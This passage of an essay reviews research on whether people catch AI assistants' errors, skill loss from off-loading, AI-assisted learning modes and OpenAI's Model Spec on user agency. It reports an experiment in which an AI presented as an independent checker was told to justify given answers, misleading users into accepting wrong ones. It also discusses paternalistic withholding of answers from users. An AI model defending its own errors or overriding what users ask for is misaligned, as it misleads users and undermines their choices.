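The experiments on learners can't show how often people catch an assistant's errors, because the researchers took the assistant away before the test. Test scores don't settle the question, since someone who has copied answers for a year may do badly on a fractions test and still notice when her assistant gets a sum wrong, or may pass the test and miss the mistake because she never looked at the answer. Researchers would have to let people keep using the assistant and have it make mistakes.

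A user who accepts an assistant's wrong answer of 5/8 for 7/8 − 1/2 may not have checked it, or may have checked it and missed the error. A reminder to check might help if she didn't check, but not if she no longer knows how to subtract fractions.

### A formula for missed errors

Let *e* be the share of the assistant's answers that are wrong, *v* the chance that a user checks a wrong answer, and *d* the chance that her check exposes the error. She catches a wrong answer with probability *v* × *d* and accepts it otherwise, so:

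Share of answers that are wrong and get past her = *e* × (1 − *v* × *d*)

The numbers in this table are only illustrative.

| | *e* | *v* | *d* | Wrong answers that get past her, out of all answers | Share of the errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3% | 60% |
| Her checks fail more often | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.75% | 75% |
| She checks less often | 5% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.2% | 84% |
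| Better assistant, little checking | 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95% | 95% |

Losing a skill lowers *d*, the chance that a user who checks a wrong answer catches the error. This matters most for people who check a lot. If 5 in 100 answers are wrong and a user checks half of those, a fall in *d* from 0.8 to 0.5 lets through another 0.75 errors per 100 answers. If she checks only a tenth of them, it lets through another 0.15. So even if Salomon is right that people who off-load keep little skill, the loss may do little extra harm among users who hardly ever check. But his account also bears on *v*, the share of wrong answers that users check, because a mindfully engaged user probably checks more often.

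The last row supports judging person and tool together. A careless user with the better assistant accepts fewer than a third as many wrong answers as a fairly careful user with the worse one. If the assistant's error rate fell from 5% to 3%, the careful user could stop checking and be no worse off.

The last column illustrates Bainbridge's worry. The user with the better assistant misses 95% of its errors, which is tolerable only while errors stay rare. If she started asking about an unfamiliar subject, where the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, she would accept 4.75 wrong answers per 100, compared with 3 for the user who kept checking.

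Gan and Gan use a numerical illustration to show how an organisation that relies on an automated checker could become poor at catching errors when the checker fails, without having been careless. The organisation decides how much to spend on keeping its human reviewers in practice. With the least informative checker they consider, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With the most informative one, it no longer finds routine practice worth paying for, and it catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when the checker fails. The more informative checker still lowers the organisation's total expected cost. These figures come from a model, so they show that the problem is possible but don't measure how common it is.

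The formula treats checking and skill as separate, but each can affect the other. Users often check because something looks odd, and noticing that takes some skill. Checking also gives them practice, so a user who checks less could lose skill, notice fewer oddities and check even less.

### Programmers who didn't learn to debug

The best experiment on whether AI weakens the skills people need to check its work is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). It involved 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once.

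The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group wrote the code by hand, while the other had an AI assistant that could read their code and produce a correct solution on request. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as they could. Neither group could use AI during the quiz.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. (In its summary, Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, says the AI group scored "17% lower". The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score.)

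The gap was largest on the debugging questions, in which people had to find errors in code and work out what caused them. This is the part of the quiz closest to catching an assistant's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the gap arose because people without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to fix them themselves. Salomon would call this skill stretching, and people who used the assistant had fewer chances to do it.

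Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
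| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of the people who had no AI. The fraction solvers and the Chinese students showed the same pattern.

But people chose how to use the assistant, the groups had only two to seven members, and Shen and Tamkin don't claim that the way people worked caused their scores. The four who kept asking the AI to find their bugs had the lowest scores and took the longest. Off-loading the debugging may have kept them from learning it, or they may have asked for so much help because they were struggling from the start. The 86% comes from two people, who may just have been good programmers.

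Nobody in the experiment knew Trio beforehand, so it measured skill that people didn't gain. It can't show that an expert who off-loads her debugging will forget how to do it. The quiz came right after the task, so we don't know whether the gap would have lasted a week. The engineers looked for bugs in quiz questions, not in code that their own assistant had just given them. No one tested whether the AI group would have been worse at reviewing the assistant's Trio code the next day, though that is a fair inference.

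In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 senior software engineering students who spent a semester building a web application in teams, and held focus groups with some of them. Some students had let AI make their design decisions, then found that they could no longer evaluate the code it wrote. One called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter". These students were stuck with a codebase they had created but didn't understand, so they relied on AI even more.

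We would expect this downward spiral if people need skill to check the AI's work and lose that skill when they stop checking. Other students avoided it and kept control by having the AI work in small steps that they could test, or by asking it to explain its code. Some who had lost their judgment regained it after the teachers relaxed the deadlines and taught a session on working with AI. But Cassee and colleagues relied on what students said and didn't measure how many of the AI's errors the students missed.

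### How often people follow a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026) ran the largest set of experiments on how people respond to an assistant's errors, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave 1,372 people reasoning questions that have a tempting wrong answer. The best-known question of this type asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The right answer is five cents. The tempting answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

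Most participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These scores were about 25 percentage points higher and 14 points lower than without AI, though the paper's abstract rounds the latter to 15.

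These averages include many questions on which people never opened the chat, since they consulted it only a little more than half the time. Reports of how often people followed its wrong answers differ because the paper gives several figures, all of them for questions on which people did consult it:

- In the first experiment, they followed the wrong answer 79.8% of the time.
- Across all three experiments, they followed it 73.2% of the time.
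- Among people who received both payment for right answers and feedback, the figure was 57.9%.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. But they infer the lack of scrutiny from the answer itself, so they can't distinguish someone who thought for two minutes and still found ten cents convincing from someone who copied it at once. In the formula's terms, they measured the product *v* × *d*, but not *v* or *d* separately.

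Many people who followed a wrong answer would also have got the question wrong on their own. Suppose that when people in the first experiment ignored the chatbot, they did as well as the group without AI. Then, for the overall average to be 31.5%, people who consulted it and received a wrong answer must have been right about 19% of the time, 27 points below the group without AI. Out of every 100 times that people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 times. They would have been right without it in roughly 27 of those cases, and probably wrong anyway in the other 53 or so. This estimate is rough because the people who chose to consult the chatbot may have been better or worse at these questions than the rest.

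### What payment and feedback changed

The third experiment better shows how much people could have caught. Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after every question whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were telling good advice from bad rather than distrusting everything.

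People could therefore catch many of the errors they miss if they tried. The students who used a rigged calculator weren't any more suspicious when they had a chance of winning $5, so the feedback may have mattered more than the money. The feedback showed people that the chatbot was sometimes wrong, right after they had relied on it. The chatbot experiment can't separate the effects of feedback and money, because the same people got both.

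Payment and feedback also helped when people had no AI on a question, raising their score from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, the score rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. The motivated group therefore scored about 19 points lower with a wrong chatbot than with no AI, compared with about 12 points lower for the other group. Motivation raised scores, but it didn't remove the disadvantage of having a plausible wrong answer available.

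In the first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test were much less likely to follow a wrong answer, and people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow one. Time also mattered. When people in the second experiment had only 30 seconds per question, they rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 6% of cases.

People also cannot easily tell when their own checking has failed. Those with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers than those without it (77% compared with 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. This is a problem for studies that ask people how well they can check. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people three times, describes an erosion of their competence at verifying AI output, but its figures are ratings of confidence. A fall in confidence could mean that people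 have become worse at checking or more realistic about how well they do it.

Real assistants make far fewer errors than the one in these experiments, so people in everyday life could miss a larger share of them because they have less reason to look. But Shaw and Nave used questions that easily lead people to the wrong answer, and an assistant's mistakes about a familiar subject, such as the user's own job, may be much easier to spot.

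### When checking is the whole task

Researchers can isolate how well people check answers by giving them no other task. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and a third saw an explanation by an AI. The researchers excluded people who had barely opened this material.

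| | Full article | Relevant paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The overall differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the AI explanations clearly made people worse at catching errors. These averages imply that people with the explanations caught about 40% of the wrong answers, compared with about 74% for people with the full article and 81% for those with the paragraphs. The explanations did the most harm when the answer was complicated, such as a list of threats to an animal.

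The explanations were an unusually bad form of help. Irons and colleagues told people that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. People who followed the explanations thought they were relying on an independent check. An AI instructed to look for mistakes might have helped them catch more. But people often ask an assistant to explain its own answer, and the assistant may well defend it.

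The formula for missed errors leaves out a benefit of the explanations. People who saw them accepted about 98% of the right answers, while people who had the full article accepted 91%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the group with explanations would have judged about 95% of the answers correctly, and the group with the article only about 90%. Checking can lead people to reject good answers, and when the assistant is very reliable, they may do this more often than they catch bad ones. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

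### Why people check, and why they stop

Most people who use AI say that they check it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. They asked an open question about checking and got 890 usable answers. Three-quarters of these people said they checked at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. About a quarter said they compared the output with other sources, often through a search engine. (Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI products.)

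People may overstate how much they check, and "at least sometimes" fits a *v* of 0.1 as well as one of 0.9. Their reasons are more informative. Some checked because the matter was important, because it was for work or because they had caught the AI in a mistake before. Others didn't check because they only used it for fun, or because checking would use up the time they had hoped to save. The last reason is a strong one, since someone who redoes every sum the assistant does for her gains nothing by asking.

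About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew. This is efficient for someone with enough knowledge, but it fails for errors that look plausible, as Kelley and colleagues point out. Because this kind of checking depends on what people already know, losing skill can make them check less often as well as less effectively.

Several people said they had checked at first and stopped once the AI had proved reliable. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, builds a model around this. A person starts with some belief about how reliable the assistant is and updates it with each answer. Suppose she hears that an assistant is right 90% of the time and gives that as much weight as ten answers of her own experience. After 40 answers in a row that turn out to be right, her estimate is:

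(10 × 0.9 + 40) / (10 + 40) = 0.98

She now expects one error in 50 answers instead of one in ten, so she checks less. Trattner also claims that she learns to judge for herself mainly by checking. If so, an assistant that is always right could leave its users worse at judging alone than one they know makes mistakes, even if they get a correct explanation after every answer. Trattner calls this the "accuracy paradox".

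If Trattner is right, off-loading reduces *v* first and *d* later. The paper tests this idea only in simulations, which can't show that people behave this way. But it predicts that when a task can't be done without making the check, the assistant's reliability should not affect what people learn. If people who trust the assistant still learn less from such tasks, something besides missed checks must be the cause, such as paying less attention to the explanations.

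### Software teams that review less

Programmers at companies are probably the best group to study for real damage, because they have off-loaded a great deal to AI and their employers record every change to the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) each developer completed.

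At one company, the average developer went from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of them. The total volume of changes tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

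Code quality apparently didn't collapse, as one might have expected if people's checks had been keeping a lot of bad code out. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo a change after it has gone in, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse, drawn from more than two years of real work.

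The revert data are much weaker evidence that people can still catch the AI's errors, because a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem. If the developers had become worse at noticing problems, errors in the code could have increased without an increase in reverts. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and quick fixes miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

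The effect of less human review might also be too small to see in these figures. Suppose that only reviews with a comment involve a real check, and that these checks catch 80% of errors. By the formula, the share of errors that human reviewers miss would rise by about a fifth, from 69% to 83%, and the automated reviewers could have caught the additional errors. The company's experience may therefore support the view that we should judge people and tools together, but it doesn't show what the people would catch if the automated review failed.

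Other records also suggest that people are reviewing code less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in 224 organisations reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points less of those that did. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted code as they had on all code in early 2024. They were writing 46% as many on the rest, so comments also fell on code without visible signs of AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most changes made by a person together with AI closed without any explicit review.

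But people don't always examine AI-written code less closely. He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Human reviewers were as likely to look at the AI-written ones, left about 9% more comments on them and took about 20% longer over them. Review at that company seems to have fallen mostly because there was too much code for the reviewers to read, which would be a problem even if their skills were as good as ever.

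### The experiment nobody has run

No study yet shows that off-loading makes people worse at catching an assistant's errors later. To test this, a study would need to give an assistant that makes mistakes to people who have off-loaded to different degrees, then compare how well they catch the mistakes. The closest studies each include only part of this design.

| | Compared different amounts of past off-loading? | Later tested whether people caught the tool's errors? |
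|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Yes, at random | No, only errors in quiz questions |
| Colonoscopy in Poland | Yes, before and after AI arrived | No, only growths found without AI |
| Shaw and Nave | No | Yes |
| Irons and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Rigged calculators | No | Yes |
| Altered lists | Yes, for a single list | Yes, but the tool was a file |

The altered lists are the closest evidence on this question, but the people who missed the added word had failed to memorise a list rather than lost a skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a month-long study of fake news, found that people's unaided judgment got worse, but it had no comparison group and tested people on news items rather than on the AI's mistakes.

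Gan and Gan found nothing that isolates even the simpler link between a change in people's practice and their later ability to detect errors on their own. They propose following workers over time, recording what the workers still do themselves and repeatedly testing what they can detect.

A randomised experiment could have some junior accountants give their reconciliations to an assistant for six months while others do half of theirs by hand. Both groups would then use the same assistant, with a few errors planted in its entries, and the software would measure *v* by recording which entries they opened and recalculated. To measure *d*, everyone would then examine a fixed set of the assistant's entries, some of them wrong. Without this second test, accountants who had merely got used to trusting the assistant would look as if they had lost their skill.

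People who off-load probably do get worse at catching errors that take the neglected skill to see. Shen and Tamkin's debugging scores suggest this, and someone who never learned how a library works is unlikely to be able to review code that uses it. We don't know how large the effect is or whether it also appears in people who were once experts. For now, not checking looks like the bigger problem. Payment and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected a wrong answer, within a single session and without retraining. An employer who wants fewer mistakes this year should probably start by giving people the time and a reason to check, though this will help less and less if the people checking never learned the work.

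## Whether talking with an assistant is shared thinking, and whether design can make it so

An AI assistant is an object that holds conversations, so it fits both of the encyclopedia's categories, shared cognition and off-loading. People who expect conversation to teach something will expect a long chat about common denominators to make the user better at fractions, while those who see the assistant as an elaborate calculator won't.

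### Whether a machine can share in thinking

Suppose a student tells an assistant that 7/8 − 1/2 is 6/6, because she subtracted the numerators and the denominators separately. The assistant asks whether taking something away from 7/8 could leave a whole. She realises that it couldn't, drops her rule and asks what to do about the different denominators. The assistant's question addressed her particular mistake and led her to revise her own reasoning, whereas a calculator would have shown 0.375 whatever she was thinking.

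Assistants can also change much firmer beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues) describes an experiment by Costello and colleagues, who asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot reply to those reasons. Belief fell by 22%, and the reduction lasted. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without counterevidence, so people were apparently responding to the arguments and not just to the attention.

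Shared cognition has to run both ways, though, so the user must also be able to change what the assistant does. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* that this happens among programmers. They surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, who described learning new skills with AI and writing down standards they had previously kept in their heads. Those standards then guided the AI's work.

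Choudhuri and colleagues call developers and AI "joint learners" and, like Salomon, build on Vygotsky. But they point out that Vygotsky assumed a reliable guide, whereas an AI can supply skills faster than it can judge its own work. A developer whose judgment doesn't keep up becomes a "hollow orchestrator", someone who approves work she can no longer assess. Fewer than one in ten of the developers invited to the survey replied, and it records how they describe their work, so it doesn't show whether anyone's judgment got better or worse.

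In *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, Dror and Harnad deny that exchanges with a machine like today's assistants could be shared thinking. They wrote before such assistants existed, but their argument applies directly. They argue that understanding a word is thinking, while breathing and keeping one's balance are not, because a person is conscious while she understands the word. Without that condition, anyone can define "cognition" as widely or narrowly as they like, and nothing separates a thinker from any other complicated system. They therefore count a state as cognitive only if it is mental, meaning that someone feels it, and they consider a mind spread over people and tools about as likely as the US government having a migraine.

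On their view, an assistant extends a person's thinking as a telescope extends her sight, without doing any thinking itself. She can therefore off-load work onto it but can't share thinking with it. Their one exception is a robot that could pass the Turing Test, which roughly means that people couldn't tell its abilities from a person's. They think such a robot would almost certainly have mental states, although nobody can be sure about any mind except their own. Because they specify a robot, an assistant that only talks well in a chat window may not qualify.

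Dror and Harnad concede that people are unaware of how their own minds produce a result, so remembering a word and finding it with Google feel much the same. They leave the reader to decide whether the unconscious processes behind thought could then include Google. A reader who decides that they could has rejected a good part of Dror and Harnad's case. They also don't divide people from machines as sharply as the encyclopedia does. They write that language lets people off-load onto one another's brains, and that when two people collaborate, each thought belongs to one of them rather than to the pair.

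The two sides disagree about whether thinking has to be conscious, and no test of learning can settle that. Both could watch the student correct her mistake, agree on every word on the screen and on her test score a week later, and still disagree about whether she and the assistant had thought together.

### What the user does

Salomon's account predicts that what someone retains from working with a partner depends more on how she works with it than on whether it is a person or a machine. This prediction doesn't depend on whether the assistant is conscious. If the assistant's question makes a student estimate 7/8 − 1/2, she has done the estimating, whether or not the assistant understood her.

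If two students received exactly the same messages, one from a human tutor and one from an assistant, Salomon would expect them to retain about the same amount. Their beliefs about their partner might still lead to different results. The student with the tutor might be too embarrassed to admit confusion, and the student with the assistant might accept its answers too readily. Researchers can measure such differences without deciding what a machine feels.

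There is a little evidence comparing help from people with help from machines. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which learning gains from an AI's mathematics hints didn't differ from those from human tutors' hints. This fits the prediction, though it doesn't prove that the hints were equally good. The prediction also covers people who get answers rather than hints from a tutor or an assistant, but the comparison doesn't include them.

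Another result fits less well. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples. They put in less effort during practice, yet later wrote better letters unaided than people who had received personal feedback from human editors. If engagement means effort, this is the opposite of what Salomon would expect. He could reply that someone can study a good example mindfully without working hard, but researchers can check this only if they measure that kind of engagement separately from effort. Writing cover letters may also be unusually easy to learn from examples, because most of what makes a letter good is visible on the page.

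### A month of talking about the news

If conversation were enough to produce shared thinking, people who talked a problem through with an assistant would get better at similar problems. Rani and colleagues tested this with 67 people from the United States and Britain, who judged whether news items were real or fake. Each item was a headline with a picture, and an AI had generated the fakes.

The study lasted four weeks, with sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, a participant first judged four items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot for up to nine rounds per item and judged them again. Finally, she judged new items without help. The chatbot was GPT-4o with web search, instructed to persuade her if she was wrong and back her up if she was right. Rani and colleagues had tested it on the items beforehand and dropped the six it got wrong, which left 49.

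People's accuracy was 21.3 percentage points higher after the conversations than before. Those who were initially wrong about an item changed their minds in 81% of conversations. But on the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because people mistook fake items for real ones.

Rani and colleagues conclude that the AI undermined people's long-term independent judgment. That is possible, but their data don't establish it. If people had lost skill over the month, they should also have done worse at the start of the last session, two weeks after they last used the chatbot. Their accuracy at that point was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the study, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the difference could be due to chance. In week 2, accuracy had been 3.4 points higher than at the start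 of the study.

The clearer decline appeared only immediately after people had used the chatbot. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness caused at least part of it, and that people partly recovered between sessions. The study also had no group that did the sessions without AI, so boredom with judging headlines by week 4, or harder items that week, could also explain the decline.

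The study is better evidence that conversation alone doesn't teach. By week 4, participants had each discussed eight items at length with a chatbot that was right about all of them, but they showed no sign of judging new items better. This is probably partly because the chatbot's instructions let the user's reasons change how it argued but not what it concluded, which made the exchange closer to persuasion than to shared thinking.

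Users also seem to have become more passive. By a count of key phrases, their agreement with the chatbot rose from 21% to 29% over the month, while the chatbot's questioning of them fell from 36% to 26%. Signs of independent thinking stayed at 6 or 7%. One participant described what Salomon and Globerson would call free riding: the chatbot had checked the sources, so "I was fairly passive in this process".

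Rani and colleagues also looked at which kinds of conversation were associated with better judgment. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people did slightly worse while they had its help and better on the new fake items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). Salomon would predict this, but the evidence is weak because the researchers compared 21 conversational moves with accuracy at three points, and chance alone could have produced about three significant results. Asking people how confident they were, which also seems likely to prompt thinking, was associated with much worse judgment afterwards (−0.42). To find out whether the way people use an assistant makes a difference, researchers have to vary that use in an experiment.

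### Showing people how they use the assistant

Maier and colleagues changed how people used an assistant without restricting the help it could give. In August 2026 they had 704 people in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test alone. Most had an assistant during practice, which offered guidance by default and gave the full answer to anyone who explicitly asked. Everyone saw the correct solution after each problem.

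Some people also got feedback after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding on the next problems. It didn't tell them to ask for less. Others earned points for doing more of the work: 10 for a right answer with no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. One group got both the feedback and the points.

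| | People | Problems on which they asked for the answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone asked for the answer to a problem (an odds ratio of 0.47) and raised their odds of getting a test question right by about half (1.51). The differences between the averages look smaller. The two groups with feedback asked for the answer on about 12% of problems and scored 66%, while the two AI groups without it asked on about 16% and scored 60%.

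Maier and colleagues assigned the feedback at random, and unlike the tutor in the Turkish classrooms, their assistant withheld nothing. But both results were only just statistically significant, using a test that the researchers had decided in advance to limit to effects in the direction they expected. Both would narrowly miss the threshold on the more usual test, which allows for effects in either direction.

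Fewer requests for answers probably don't explain the whole improvement. Among the people with AI, asking for the answer to an extra 10% of the problems went with an odds ratio of 0.68 on each test question. Feedback reduced asking by about half that amount. Even if asking for answers caused all of the harm it went with, the reduction would raise the odds of a right answer by a factor of only about 1.2:

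1 / √0.68 ≈ 1.21

The feedback may also have made people read the solutions more carefully, or try harder on the test, which came straight after practice. Or the estimate of 1.51 may be too high by chance. A test a week later would help separate learning from effort.

The feedback seems to have worked mainly by breaking the habit of asking for full answers. About 38% of people who got only feedback asked for at least one full answer, almost the same as in the group with AI alone. But after asking for one, people with feedback asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for those without it.

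The points had no clear effect on test scores or requests for answers. People who could earn points for effort used the assistant on fewer problems, but when they used it, they asked for the full answer 63% of the time, compared with 51% for people with feedback alone. Maier and colleagues suggest that the points made people less inclined to use the assistant but didn't help them judge what kind of help to ask for. The points were worth no money, so a reward with real value might have had more effect.

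The people with feedback did about as well on the test as those who had never had AI. Like the Turkish students with the tutor, they avoided a possible loss without clearly gaining anything over ordinary practice. There may have been no loss to avoid, because the group with AI alone scored only three points below the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Maier and colleagues suspect that their results differed from those of Liu and colleagues because their assistant offered guidance by default. Most of Liu's AI users had mainly asked for answers, while fewer than 40% of Maier's AI-only group ever asked for a full answer. But Maier's participants also knew from the start that they would take a test without the assistant, while Liu's lost theirs without warning. People who expect to work alone later have a reason to practise, just as people who expected to lose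 their word lists remembered more of the words.

### Thinking before delegating

Feedback reaches people after they have used the assistant, but Kewenig and colleagues tried to make them think beforehand. They had 297 people write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid working for a client. For the first brief, about half of them used an interface that asked, before the AI drafted anything, who would read the brief, what the message was and what the reader should take away. It then offered choices about how to divide up the task. For the second brief, everyone had an ordinary chat window and document.

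The group that had started with the questions wrote better briefs both times. An AI grader found small differences of 0.09 and 0.07 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Human raters, who read a sample of 107 briefs, found larger differences of 0.44 and 0.43. On the second brief, the group that had started with the questions also gave the AI clearer instructions, although nothing prompted them to this time, and they took no longer than the others.

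Three days later, about half the participants came back for a memory test. Of those who had answered the questions, 65% could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of those who had used an ordinary interface. Someone who delegates writing may remember very little about the subject, let alone keep the skill.

Because everyone had the AI for both briefs, the study shows that people got better at working with an AI, and it can't show whether they got better at writing briefs alone. Salomon might still count the improvement as a cognitive residue, since his own examples include learning to formulate an intelligent question. An employer whose staff always have an assistant might care about little else. But better instructions don't help someone notice a false claim in the draft that comes back. (Microsoft, which sells AI assistants, employs all five researchers.)

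Kewenig and colleagues mention another experiment that did test people without AI. Students who had to come up with ideas before consulting a chatbot did no better at first, but made the largest gains on a later task without it. This closely fits Salomon's idea of mindful engagement.

A designer can also change the assistant's explanations. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, point out that most AI explanations justify the AI's answer and ignore what the user was thinking. For 7/8 − 1/2, such an explanation would say that 1/2 equals 4/8, which leaves 3/8. A contrastive explanation would start from the answer the user probably had in mind. It might say that subtracting the tops and the bottoms gives 6/6, which can't be right because it is more than 7/8.

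In an experiment with 628 people, those who saw contrastive explanations later made better decisions on their own than those who saw ordinary ones. Their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. The system predicted the answer a person was likely to give, so it could address their reasoning without a conversation. Static text can apparently do part of what makes a good conversation useful. But this comparison doesn't show that people learned more than they would have by practising without AI.

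### Learning modes

AI companies already use some of these ideas in their products. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a Study Mode, Google's Gemini has Guided Learning and Anthropic's Claude has a Learning Mode. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes Study Mode as leading learners through a problem with questions and hints instead of showing the full answer, and Guided Learning as explaining ideas gradually and checking the user's understanding along the way. The paper adds that nobody had yet evaluated such modes systematically in live classrooms.

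There is still little independent evidence on the three modes. *TeachLM* (2025) describes dozens of conversations with them and calls their teaching abilities "rudimentary". The modes often gave answers away, missed what the learner already knew, relied on multiple-choice questions and handled confusion badly. These were informal tests by people presenting a rival model, and the companies have since replaced the underlying models. But a mode that gives the answer away after a little pressure would leave users in much the same position as an ordinary chatbot, so the complaint deserves a proper test.

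Contractor and Reyes describe a larger trial of Guided Learning, in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used it in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, and the rest had their usual lessons. Google's LearnLM team ran the trial, so it isn't independent. The trial can show whether Guided Learning adds something to ordinary teaching, but not whether it works better than plain Gemini, because no class used that.

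Another trial in their collection made a more useful comparison. Students who had guidance in using AI scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a test without AI, while those who used it without guidance gained only 0.09. A gap that large from a single trial will probably shrink in a repeat. Even if it shrank to a third of its size, guidance would still matter more than most of the measured differences between tools.

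### What companies ask of their assistants

A learning mode helps only people who turn it on, so the assistant's instructions for ordinary use matter more. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. One of its five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

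The Spec also limits how far a model should go in deciding what is good for someone. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model which privately decides what a person "really" wants undermines her agency and risks "paternalism or worse". The model may instead raise things she has overlooked and help her reflect. In the Spec's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its guess about her eventual decision as one she has already made.

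This would let an assistant helping with fractions remind a student that she has an exam on Friday and offer to go through the method. If she still wants the answer, the assistant should give it to her. Maier's feedback comes close to this, because it showed people what they had been doing and let them decide what to do next.

Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz says it emphasises character and virtue, whereas the Spec relies on principles and rules. Anthropic's approach presumably relies more on Claude to judge whether someone wants a quick answer or wants to learn.

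A company's published intentions are weak evidence of what its assistant does. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026), OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. An outside researcher could check progress by asking a model the same homework question with different stated user goals and recording whether it gives an answer, a hint or a choice.

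### The objection to withholding answers

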